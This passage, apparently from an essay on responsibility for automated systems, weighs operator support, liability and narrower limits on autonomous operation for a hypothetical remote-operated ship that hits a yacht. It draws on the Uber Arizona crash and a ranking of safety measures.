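| Better support for the operator | The owner gains a duty to provide a second operator, and the supplier a duty to raise the alert earlier. The operator's accountability line stays, but only for alerts that leave enough time. | The owner may blame the operator for ignoring the new equipment |
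| Liability for the supplier or owner | Lines labelled "liable" run from the companies to the injury. The operator's duty to take over does not change. | The operator may still face prosecution, and the next alert may be just as late |
| Narrower limits on autonomous operation | The duty to take over at short notice disappears from these waters. The operator steers near yachts, and the owner answers for keeping the ship within the limits. | The operator may steer badly, and the owner needs more staff |

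After the Arizona crash, Uber mostly chose better support. It put a second operator back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and let the Volvo's own emergency braking work again. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. Lawton and colleagues suggest another form of support for doctors, in which the software predicts the result of each option instead of recommending one. A ship's display could show where the yacht would be if the ship turned, slowed down or kept its course. An operator who had enough time to look at these options and chose one would have made a real decision and could more fairly answer for it.

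Liability helps the injured person more than the operator. The supplier may also try to avoid its share. Lawton and colleagues warn that a software company's contract may stop a doctor who has lost a case from recovering part of the money from the company. They mention a proposal for doctors and software companies to pool the risk through insurance. For ships, a pool could pay the injured sailor first and let the companies argue about fault later. But it would not protect a remote operator from prosecution, just as Uber's settlement did not protect its driver.

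Johnsen and Park's ranking of safety measures helps in choosing among the remedies. They put removing a hazard first, then replacing it with something safer, then engineering measures such as better alarms, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Narrower limits belong near the top because they remove the late takeover altogether. Better displays come in the middle and extra training lower down. Liability is not on the list, because it takes effect only after someone has been hurt, though the prospect of paying may persuade a company to adopt the other measures.

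The owner of the invented ship should therefore first keep the navigation system out of waters where it cannot give the operator enough warning. Elsewhere, the owner should provide the second operator, the supplier should provide the earlier alert, and both companies should carry insurance for whatever still goes wrong. The ship might still hit a yacht after a ten-minute warning. If the operator was trained, had a working connection and no other ship in trouble, and did nothing, the line in the diagram can fairly end at the operator.
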